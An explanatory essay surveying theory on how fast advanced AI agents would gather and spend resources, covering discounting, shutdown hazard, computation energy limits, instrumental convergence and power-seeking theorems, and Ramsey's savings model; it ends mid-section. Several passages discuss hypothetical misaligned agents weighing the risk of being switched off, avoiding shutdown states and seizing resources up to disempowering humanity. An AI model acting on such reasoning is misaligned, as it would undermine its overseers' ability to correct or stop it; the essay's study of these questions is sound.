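# How fast advanced AI agents would act and how they would use resources

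## What it means for an agent to choose its speed

In AI theory, an agent is a system that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal. Arguments about very advanced agents often assume that they would act as fast and gather as much as they could. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes a superintelligent agent without rivals that sends out self-reproducing probes, so that a sphere of its machinery grows around the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light. *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, describes a civilization that also expands early and fast, but then does almost nothing for about 1.4 trillion years, because each joule would power more computation in a colder universe.

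Both agents hurry to gather resources but differ over when to use them, which Bostrom's argument leaves largely open. He notes that extra computing resources could let a superintelligence run both faster and for longer. But energy used to run faster this year is not available to keep the machine running later.

### Four speeds

"Fast" can describe four different rates, and an agent can be fast in one and slow in another. Gathering is the rate at which an agent brings resources under its control, as when a farmer harvests a whole wheat crop in one dry week. Thinking is the rate at which it reasons, as when a chess player in a blitz game chooses a move in three seconds. Acting on the world is the rate at which it changes things outside itself, which is limited by how long outside processes take. A baker who decides on a loaf in an instant still waits an hour for the dough to rise. Spending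 is the rate at which an agent uses up what it holds, and it can be much slower than gathering, since the farmer's household may take a year to eat the wheat it harvested in a week.

The four speeds constrain one another. An agent must act on the world to gather distant matter, and thinking uses energy, so a software agent spends a good part of its resources on thinking.

The combination that suits an agent depends first on its final goal, meaning what it wants as an end in itself. Bostrom's deliberately odd examples include calculating the decimals of pi and counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Money, energy and speed usually matter to an agent only as means, but a final goal can include a deadline. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible by Friday has no use for stored energy on Saturday. Without a deadline, it might accept a very long wait for a few more digits.

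### Clock speed and subjective time

Software differs most from a person in how it thinks. A processor moves a program from one state to the next at each tick of a clock, and the result does not depend on the time between ticks. An operator can therefore run the same program on a faster chip, give it a tenth of the processor's time, or save its state and resume it a century later from the same step.

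A brain's speed can't be adjusted this way, because it depends on the chemistry of its cells. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the fastest observed neurons fire 1,000 times per second and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, about a half-millionth of the speed of light. Nobody can raise those figures at will, and a brain that loses its blood supply for a few minutes suffers damage instead of pausing.

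Clock speed here means the number of steps of thought that a mind on a computer completes per second of physical time. A chip may need billions of its own clock cycles for one such step. Subjective time is time as measured by the mind's own processing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of an uploaded mind, a software copy of a particular human brain, running a thousand times faster than the original. One second of physical time is then about 17 minutes for the upload, which could finish the morning newspaper while watching a dropped coffee mug fall slowly towards the floor. They think a millionfold speed-up should be physically possible without shrinking the brain or rewriting its software. At that speed, a subjective year would take 31 seconds of physical time.

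Subjective time in this sense is different from the feeling that time is dragging or flying. A stimulant may make an hour seem long, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it probably leaves the speed of the brain's basic operations much as it was, so the person's subjective time has hardly changed. A change of clock speed alters the count of steps but may not affect how things feel. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilization whose subjective time kept pace with its computation would not experience a slowdown.

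A faster clock does not speed up anything outside the computer. For a mind running at a million times human speed, an hour of waiting for dough to rise would last 114 subjective years. Such a mind might well prefer to pause until the dough was ready, but it could not get the hour back afterwards. Sandberg (2019), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, credits Örjan Ekeberg with first making the point that time is a non-renewable resource, unlike energy, which an agent can store and use later.

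### Impatience and danger

How long an agent will wait depends on how much a later good counts for it now. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, write the value of an option as its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay. In the simplest case the weight shrinks at a constant discount rate, the rate per unit of time at which an agent values a later good less than the same good now. With a discount rate ρ, continuously compounded, a good t years away keeps a fraction e^(−ρt) of its value. At 3% a year, a good 100 years away keeps e^(−3), or about 5%. Small differences in the rate become enormous over long waits:

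| Discount rate per year | Value kept after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 3% | 74% | 5% | about one part in ten trillion |

A constant discount rate also keeps plans stable. The relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so an agent that decides today to save its energy for year 100 instead of year 90 will still prefer that plan in year 89. People tend not to behave this way. Economists and psychologists usually describe them with hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate is high for short delays and lower for long ones. Someone who discounts like this can sincerely plan to wait and then spend early.

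Computer scientists more often work in steps and use a discount factor, written γ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a reward one step away. An agent with a γ near 1 is patient, but how patient depends on the length of the step. A discount rate of 3% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.97 when each step lasts a year. With the same γ, an agent that takes ten steps a second gives a reward ten seconds away a weight of only about 5%.

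Variable clock speed raises the same difficulty. Suppose an agent discounts at 3% per subjective year. If it runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, it values a good about eight calendar days away at half as much as the same good now. Time it spends paused adds no discount. Sandberg and colleagues use this to argue that even a somewhat impatient civilization could rationally pause for a large enough reward, provided the risk was small.

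That proviso matters, because an agent can have reason to hurry without any impatience at all. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time of losing the ability to act or to benefit. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the term to humanity as a whole, where it is the risk of existential catastrophe per period. For a single AI system the hazard might be that its operators switch it off. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), and an agent that needs to survive in order to collect its reward must multiply the two weights together:

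e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t)

An agent's discount rate and hazard rate add together. An agent with no impatience and a 3% hazard rate should give a reward 100 years away a weight of 5%, the same as a perfectly safe agent that discounts at 3%. If an agent has both rates at 3%, the weight falls to 0.25%. Suppose that stored resources become 5% more useful each year. An agent that discounts at 3% and faces no danger does better to keep them. If the same agent faces a 4% hazard rate, its total rate is 7%, and it does better to spend them at once.

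Still, impatience is part of what the agent wants, while danger comes from its surroundings, and the agent may be able to reduce it, for instance by building backups. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilizations to have minimized threats to their survival, and so to have little reason to discount the future strongly. Danger also continues in calendar time, so even if a pause suspends the agent's impatience, someone could still shut it down permanently during the pause. And danger only reduces the weight of outcomes that need the agent's continued presence. An agent that cares what happens after its own shutdown has reason to act soon, but it need not care any less about results that will arrive without it.

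Aschenbrenner and Trammell find that faster technological development may raise the risk per period in the short run but typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because civilization spends less time at each level of technology. Impatience does not necessarily lead an agent to gather resources slowly. Bostrom observes that discounting shrinks the present cost of a probe launched in 100 million years by the same factor as the present value of the resources it would acquire.

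### The energy price of a thought

An agent with a limited supply of energy also has to ask what each step of thought costs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must pay a minimum price whenever it destroys information. The reasoning, as Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, sets it out, starts from the fact that the laws of motion never merge two distinct physical states into one. Resetting a bit to 0 does merge two logical states, since the bit may have held either 0 or 1 beforehand. The lost distinction has to turn up elsewhere, normally as heat in the surroundings. Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must dissipate to erase one bit:

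E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit. At 3 K, close to the present temperature of the cosmic background radiation, it is 2.9 × 10^−23 joules per bit, so a joule could erase a hundred times as many bits. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put the energy use of modern computers at about a billion times the room-temperature limit.

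Refrigeration doesn't let an agent avoid the energy requirement of running at room temperature. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to a room at 300 K, which brings the total energy back to the room-temperature amount. To use less energy by running cold, an agent needs somewhere cold to release its heat.

Reversible computation erases no information, so each step's outputs always determine its inputs. In principle, it is not subject to Landauer's limit and can use arbitrarily little energy. An ordinary AND gate is not reversible, because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0, but adding one stored number to another is, because subtraction undoes it.

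In the clocked machines that Bennett considers, the heat given off per step approaches zero only as the speed does. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for reversible circuits, describes the trade-off between speed and energy in practical electronics as "roughly one for one". On that rule, an agent that slows its clock tenfold uses a tenth as much energy per step. It can therefore run ten times as many steps on a fixed store of energy, but completing them all takes a hundred times as long.

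Memory limits how much energy an agent could save through reversible computing. A reversible program stores its intermediate results until it can run backwards to clear them, and if it has too little memory, it must compute some of them repeatedly. In the model from *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026), room for one more saved result doubles the length of computation that can finish without erasing anything, but nearly triples the number of steps. When an erasure uses less energy than a reversible step, the schedule that uses the least energy erases every intermediate result it no longer needs.

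What counts as slow depends on the hardware, though. Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, sent bits around a ring of 256 superconducting junctions and measured energy dissipation below Landauer's limit per shift at frequencies up to about 1.4 gigahertz. This is still some way from a reversible computer, because shifting a bit is the simplest operation in computing, and a second ring, which included components proposed for reversible logic, dissipated about 16 times the limit.

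### Where the choice of speed arises

Advanced agents are usually expected to gather resources quickly because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. The more widely this thesis holds, the more kinds of agent would be in a hurry. In an economy with many owners, differences in patience can also affect who ends up with the resources. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, has to weigh the risk of being shut down or replaced if it waits against the advantages of acting later and better prepared. An agent that wants to reach other galaxies loses access to some of them while it waits, because the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach.

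The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that life could think ever more slowly as the universe cools, an idea that depends mainly on how much energy thought requires. The proposal to store resources and sleep until the universe is colder depends on the same quantity, although Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that waiting currently gains nothing. Uploaded minds could set their clock speeds to suit their work and budgets. If they lived far apart, the travel time of light would set a minimum delay in any conversation, which would feel longer to faster minds.

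Researchers can test today's language models directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the models they examined discount the future several times less steeply than humans do, but that this preference is unstable across contexts.

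## Whether almost any goal calls for resources

It may be possible to predict some of what an agent will do without knowing what it wants. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave in harmful ways, because sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom finds the word misleading, since a person can have good reason to file a tax return without feeling any drive to do so.

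A system whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to avoid destruction, because it predicts that there will be fewer paperclips if someone destroys it. It also has a reason to acquire steel and factories, because it could make more paperclips with more of both. Neither reason depends on anything special about paperclips.

That argument is about the quantity of resources. Omohundro discusses speed in a later text, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), using the example of a chess robot that could improve its search algorithm. The robot uses resources on the improvement once but benefits from it for as long as it operates, so it gains most by making the improvement early. Omohundro therefore expects autonomous systems to "work rapidly" to improve how they use physical and computational resources.

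This reason to hurry has limits. If an improvement takes 100 joules to find and saves one joule a day, it takes 100 days to recover the energy, so a robot whose owner will scrap it in 60 days should not look for it. Waiting may also be better if the improvement will soon take less energy to find. An agent could also become efficient quickly and still use resources slowly. Omohundro expects these systems to avoid wasting energy, and since reversible computers use less energy per step when they run slowly, such an agent might do most of its thinking at a low speed.

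### Why more might always help

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that some things would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom notes that people gather far more resources than their bodies need, often for status. He argues that a superintelligence would want more than a modest stock even if it had nobody to impress, because mature technology would make resources both more useful and easier to obtain. An agent with such technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, backup systems and defences. It could also reach much of the observable universe by launching one successful self-reproducing probe, so the extra resources would need to be only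 slightly useful to justify the effort. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to guard the planet and to build computers that work out how best to arrange it.

Bostrom concludes that a very wide range of goals would lead a superintelligence without rivals to acquire resources without limit. Little follows from this about how fast it would act. He mentions that an agent might want algorithms that run faster on the same hardware, or engineering that builds things more quickly, but only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Speed becomes important when a delay would cause a permanent loss. For instance, an agent in a position to become the first superintelligence might gain lasting control of the future, and Bostrom expects it to put a very high value on improving its own thinking. Other agents may want to think less, like the sea squirt larva, which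 swims until it finds a rock to settle on and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom also allows that a very high discount rate could deter a superintelligence from investing in new technology. A high rate could also rule out probes, because each one uses resources at launch and returns more only later. To be worth launching at a discount rate of 3% a year, a probe that takes 100 years to return anything must return about 20 times the resources it used. An agent that finds a probe's return too small today will also find it too small in every later century.

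### A model without a clock

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled the argument mathematically. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions.

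Benson-Tilsen and Soares then consider a region that the agent doesn't care about, such as one where humans live. They use "cheap lunch" to mean a plan that produces new resources in a region without permanently using any up. Building solar panels, for example, takes energy at first, but the panels later replace it. They prove that every optimal plan extracts resources from the region if a cheap lunch exists there, it fits with the agent's plans elsewhere, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. The same holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it stands to gain more elsewhere than it could lose there.

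Their example is a universe of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If one such region holds three 0s, and a region it doesn't care about holds three bits of any value, the agent burns those three bits and uses the energy to turn the 0s into 1s. The agent also changes the regions it cares about, setting what it can to 1 and burning the rest.

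The agent in this model trades with others only while it gains more from trade than it would from force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that humans could hardly count on a powerful agent to ignore the Earth, where a square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules of biomass. The biomass therefore holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An agent that plans for years would gain far more from collecting sunlight than from burning the biomass, though an agent in a great hurry would burn it.

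In the model, only the final state counts, so a plan that burns the three bits at once is exactly as good as one that first idles for a million steps. The theorems therefore support the claim that agents would gather many resources, but not that they would gather them quickly.

### Options and patience

Time does enter the best-known theorem on the subject. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The discount factor γ sets how much weight it gives to later rewards. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure the power that a state s gives an agent as

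POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in the state and can't affect that reward. E is the average over a range of possible reward functions, each representing a different goal. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, so the figure doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

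A small case shows what patience does. An agent has two moves. One leads to an end state where it stays forever. The other leads to a hub, where it spends one step before choosing among three other end states. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let a be the reward in the single end state, h the reward in the hub, and M the best of the three rewards beyond it. The single end state is worth a/(1 − γ), and the hub is worth h + γM/(1 − γ). After multiplying both by (1 − γ), the agent should go to the hub when

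a < (1 − γ)h + γM

Since a is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it lies below a given number in that range is simply that number. The share of reward functions that favour the hub is therefore the average of the right-hand side. The average of h is 1/2 and the average of the best of three draws is 3/4, which gives

(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

An agent with a γ near 0 is as likely to choose the single end state as the hub. As γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient, the share of goals that favour the hub approaches three quarters. By the formula above, power is 1/2 in the end state and 3/4 in the hub for every γ, so patience affects how many goals make the hub's extra power worth having, but not the amount of power.

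Gathering usually takes longer than one step, and an agent may earn nothing in the meantime. If the choice comes only after n steps with ordinary random rewards, the share falls to 1/2 + γ^n/4. If those n steps bring no reward, it is 3γ^n/4:

| Discount factor per step | Choice after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 10 steps without reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 59% | 26% |
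| 0.99 | 74.8% | 73% | 68% |
| Approaching 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

So an agent's tendency to gather resources depends on how fast it can gather them. An agent that discounts at 3% a year and earns no reward while gathering will favour the three-way choice for more than half of all reward functions only if gathering takes less than about 13.5 years.

Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each move, so they don't need to assume uniform rewards. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward (γ = 1), they prove that at least as many versions favour the larger set of final options as favour the smaller. In the small case, if the four end states have different rewards, the best one lies beyond the hub in three quarters of the shuffles. Shutdown is a single state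 that the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids it, a result that later models of shutdown build on. For the same reason, most reward functions in the game Pac-Man favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

Turner and colleagues also prove results for every γ, but these require close symmetries between the options, which few environments have. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no general preference for the move with more options. Even at γ = 1, there are environments in which a detour to gain power is a mistake for most reward functions. The claim closest to Bostrom's, that agents with a γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture they extrapolate from their results. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended the theory from perfectly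 optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures and showed that the tendency becomes more common as the power at stake increases. In the small case, the share for a very patient agent rises from 75% to 90% when there are nine end states beyond the hub instead of three.

### If nobody knows what the agent wants

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants that perhaps nobody knows what a superintelligent agent will want, but concludes that this ignorance supports few predictions. He first objects to the inference in Bostrom's thesis, because whether an agent should pursue something depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives, as well as on how useful the thing would be. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he won't try to become a billionaire because he values the money less than the time it would take.

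Some people reply that a superintelligence could gather resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about its desires. An agent that loves calculating pi might dislike stopping to dismantle a planet, even if the work were easy.

He then gives the agent random desires. Each complete way the world could go, including what the agent does, gets a number for how much the agent would like it. An observer expects the same number on average for every world, thinks each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and learns nothing about one world's number from another's. In any one-off decision between two options, such as seizing a steel mill or leaving it alone, the agent is therefore exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. With more than two options the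 odds may differ, but each of n options has a chance of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being the best, which is 25% for three options.

Gallow does find three biases. One is towards options that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes, so it tends to fall in the middle, while an option with one certain result is more likely to be the best or the worst available. This bias hardly favours gathering resources, since an agent that makes itself cleverer, for example, can't easily predict what it will do afterwards. In many simple decisions, the agent is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, because changed desires may lead it to choose something it doesn't now want.

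Finally, the agent leans towards choices that lead to further choices. In one of Gallow's examples, it sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and delay doesn't make a prize worth less to the agent, it should take the first only if it likes that one best, so nine in ten such agents will wait. This is the small case above with a γ of 1. But keeping options open is different from gathering resources, and here the agent does it just by waiting. Keeping options open can even be deadly. If the agent can either choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives, random desires make it more likely to play.

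Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false and gives at best weak support for the view that superintelligence would end in catastrophe by default. But his conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that an agent's desires about different worlds are independent of one another. If an agent wants digits of pi, an observer who knows that it likes one world with a trillion digits can infer a good deal about how it would rank other worlds. Goals patterned like this benefit from extra computers far more often than desires drawn separately for every world. Whether resources matter to most agents then depends on what goals AI systems will have, which Gallow thinks is a question for empirical research.

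### How far an agent would go

A goal can give an agent a reason to gather resources without giving it a reason to take everything. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals, that it would probably pursue those things, and that it would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third claim supports the fear of a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

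Many researchers expect AI systems to lack such scruples because training is imperfect. Thorstad discusses two examples. In Stuart Russell's, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs on them. In the other, a simple agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that training will go wrong to some degree, but sees no reason to expect errors large enough to make a system indifferent to human disempowerment. When he gave GPT-4o Russell's goal and asked whether it would infect everyone, it said it would not and gave the right moral reasons. But a model's answers in conversation are weaker evidence than its actions when it has tools and something to gain.

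Thorstad objects that the theorem of Turner and colleagues chiefly concerns shutdown, and that an agent could resist being switched off without trying to take over the world. Thorstad also argues that "power" in the theorem means only the ability to achieve one's goals, which would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

His second objection is that the count depends on how one divides up the states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. In the small case, suppose Dreamland has nine states and replaces the single end state. A very patient agent wants the best of twelve states, nine of which are now in Dreamland, so three quarters of the reward functions favour going there. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour,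 designers could keep AI systems harmless by offering them a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, counting states was a poor guide in the first place.

The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he places on the two acts gives an agent that would rather rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Training on human text may make some sets of values far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shuffled versions may be more likely in practice. Their theorem is much less informative about a goal that somebody has chosen and trained for, even imperfectly, than about an arbitrary one.

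### What remains of the thesis

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad with a qualified defence. Tarsney considers agents that maximize expected utility and makes only weak assumptions about what they want: that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one they value, that no pattern of values is impossible, and that they are not indifferent to everything. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

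If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some additional ones, an agent with unknown values is more likely to choose it. If the additional lotteries let the agent do slightly better whatever it wants, the agent is almost certain to choose that position. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power may come close to giving an agent this universal advantage, although he admits that it is an idealization.

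Gallow objected that such results are trivial, because any ability is worth having if you give up nothing to get it, even the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney replies that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will also give up something for it, or accept a small risk of a bad outcome. But real choices nearly always involve giving something up, and then the two positions often can't be ranked by power.

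He proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, because it can rule that disaster out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Nobody can say which position agents in general would choose without knowing which type is more common.

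Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts most for an agent with a good chance of almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome it likes. Most agents would find such power tempting unless they already had very good prospects or stood to lose a great deal by trying. The thesis may predict little in a world of many comparably powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. One agent's power also does not always reduce another's. For example, if each friend in a group would happily go along with whatever pizza the others suggested, each has complete power over the order.

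Gallow and Tarsney agree that agents with unknown desires lean towards having more options, and Thorstad objects mainly to inferring catastrophe from this. They disagree about how often the options worth having will be easy to get, and about how much anyone can infer without knowing a trained system's goals. A dislike of seeking power could outweigh any of these reasons to seek it, but Tarsney sees no reason to think dislike is more likely than attraction if nothing else is known. His agents, like those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, value only how things end, so his defence gives them no reason to hurry.

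### Short-sighted agents

Since a γ near 0 removes the preference for the hub, designers might hope to build agents that care only about the near future. Such an agent might prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute, which requires a γ below 0.01 per minute. Some people who work on AI safety think agents like this are possible but unnatural. In their view, the thinking that lets an agent get things done over a minute also works over a decade, and nobody knows how to build an agent that has this ability without also caring about the decade. They suspect that most programs that can plan for the long term would also have long-term goals.

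One objection is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. But he claims only that almost any combination is possible in principle, so a short-sighted superintelligence could still be hard to build. The suspicion that most long-term planners have long-term goals is also not based on a count of programs. A climate model can simulate the year 2100 without having any goals for it, though it doesn't choose actions either.

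Commercial pressure is a stronger reason to expect patience. A company that wants an AI system to run a factory for a year needs one that gives weight to results a year away. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also measured patience in language models, and although it was unstable, it is evidence against extreme short-sightedness as the default.

An agent that cared only about the next minute might still grab computing power or money if it could use them within seconds. It would ignore mines, factories and space probes, because they take longer than a minute to pay off. If it thought a million times faster than a person, it would have almost two years of subjective time in that minute to plan how to get what it wanted. Impatience therefore tends to make an agent gather fewer resources in total, but more hastily.

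### Simple goals and slow machines

An older reply to the convergence argument is that an AI with a simple goal might carry it out slowly. If nobody tells a machine to calculate pi quickly, it may have no reason to take over the universe as fast as possible to do so.

This is true of goals for which time doesn't matter. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a slow plan and a fast plan with the same result are equally good. But an agent that is indifferent to speed has no reason to be slow unless slowness brings some advantage, such as lower energy use, and a small chance of being shut down each year could easily outweigh that. People also rarely build machines that are indifferent to speed. They design trading systems and search engines, for example, to respond as quickly as possible.

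A demand for speed can work for or against gathering resources. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no use for new technology or a hoard of resources, because acquiring them would delay the milk. Russell's cancer-curing system has the same kind of instruction and commandeers the whole human race. The two tasks differ in length. Suppose that a task takes W years with what the agent already has, and that it could spend g years gathering resources that would make the work m times faster. Gathering saves time if

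g + W/m < W

An agent in a hurry will gather resources first if the task is long and the resources are quick to collect, and will otherwise go straight to work. If finding a cure would take 20 years of research, spending a year building laboratories that work ten times faster cuts the total to three years. But gathering resources for more than 20 minutes can't save time on a 20-minute trip to the shop.

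### Goals that a little would satisfy

Some goals seem to need few resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. It could use more resources to check, and it has a reason to keep checking as long as doing so doesn't interfere with anything it cares about.

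The condition about costs matters a great deal, because each recount adds far less confidence than the one before. Suppose the first count has a 1% chance of being wrong, and every recount removes 99% of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises the agent's confidence from 99% to 99.99%. The second adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and the third about a hundredth of that. If the agent cares even slightly about the energy it uses, it will soon stop. It also has no reason to hurry the checks, unless somebody might steal the paperclips. A goal like this could in principle lead an agent to gather resources without limit, but the motive is very weak, and almost any competing motive would outweigh it.

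The small case gives a similar result for agents that are easy to satisfy. Suppose a very patient agent regards each end state as either good enough or not, and each has a 90% chance of being good enough. The agent needs the hub only if the single end state is not good enough and at least one of the other three is, which happens about 10% of the time. In nearly all other cases both routes satisfy it equally, so even a slight disadvantage to going to the hub would keep it away.

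Designers could try to build this contentment in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1956 that an agent might accept any plan that passes a certain threshold instead of searching for the best. They doubt that this would make a powerful agent safe, because building a second agent that does maximize would easily pass the threshold. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. This goal would directly limit the AI's growth, but if the AI cared about the total used by everyone, it might seek a great deal of power to stop others from using resources.

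## How patience affects who ends up with resources

An owner's share of an economy's resources grows or shrinks depending on how much it saves compared with other owners. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) imagined families that live forever, have the same needs and differ only in their discount rates. He concluded that such a society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By "bliss" he meant the highest rate of enjoyment that wealth could provide.

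Each family compares its discount rate with the rate of interest. As long as interest is higher, the family earns more by waiting than it requires, so it keeps saving and its consumption keeps rising. If interest is lower, the family runs down its capital and then borrows, until it has barely enough to live on after paying interest on its debts.

Economists call this the Ramsey conjecture. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a sharper version in which households also earn wages but can't borrow against them. The most patient household ends up with all the capital, and the others live on their wages. This happens because capital earns less as it becomes more plentiful, so the interest rate falls as patient households save. It stops falling only when it reaches the discount rate of the most patient household, which then has no reason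 to save more. If three households discount at 1%, 2% and 5%, the interest rate settles at 1%, and at that rate the other two would rather spend what they have. If the interest rate stayed constant instead, as Hayashi points out, some households' wealth would grow without limit while the others' shrank towards zero.

Ramsey warned that an economy might take centuries to reach its final state, since nobody can save a great deal in a short time.

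### Two owners over two centuries

The speed of the process is easy to calculate for owners with logarithmic utility, who gain the same satisfaction from each doubling of their consumption, however rich they are. Such an owner, living only on its capital, consumes a share of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate ρ. The wealth earns interest at a rate r, so after t years it has grown to

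W(t) = W(0) × e^((r − ρ)t)

Suppose two owners start with equal wealth, and one discounts the future at 1% a year while the other discounts it at 5%. After 200 years, the patient owner is e^(0.04 × 200) = e^8, or about 3,000, times as rich as the impatient one. The interest rate doesn't affect this ratio. If interest is 5%, the impatient owner's wealth stays constant and the patient owner's grows about 3,000-fold. If interest is 3%, the patient owner's wealth grows about 55-fold and the impatient owner's shrinks to about 1/55 of its starting value.

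| Years | Patient owner's wealth relative to the other's | Patient owner's share of the total | Patient owner's yearly spending relative to the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 88% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 55 | 98% | 11 |
| 200 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 596 |

The patient owner spends less for the first 40 years and more ever after. It gathers quickly because it spends slowly.

The wealth gap grows more slowly when owners' discount rates are closer. An owner that discounts at 1% needs about 6,900 years to become a thousand times as rich as one that discounts at 1.1%. If an impatient owner that discounts at 5% begins a thousand times richer than a patient one that discounts at 1%, it stays ahead for 173 years. If the impatient owner earns four percentage points more on its investments, the patient owner never gains on it. An owner that discounted at 1% per subjective year but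 thought at five times human speed would behave like the impatient owner, because it would discount at 5% per calendar year.

### Interest and growth

Ramsey also worked out how a family should spread its consumption over time. The value of one extra unit of consumption should fall each year at a rate of r − ρ. Economists now usually write this as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

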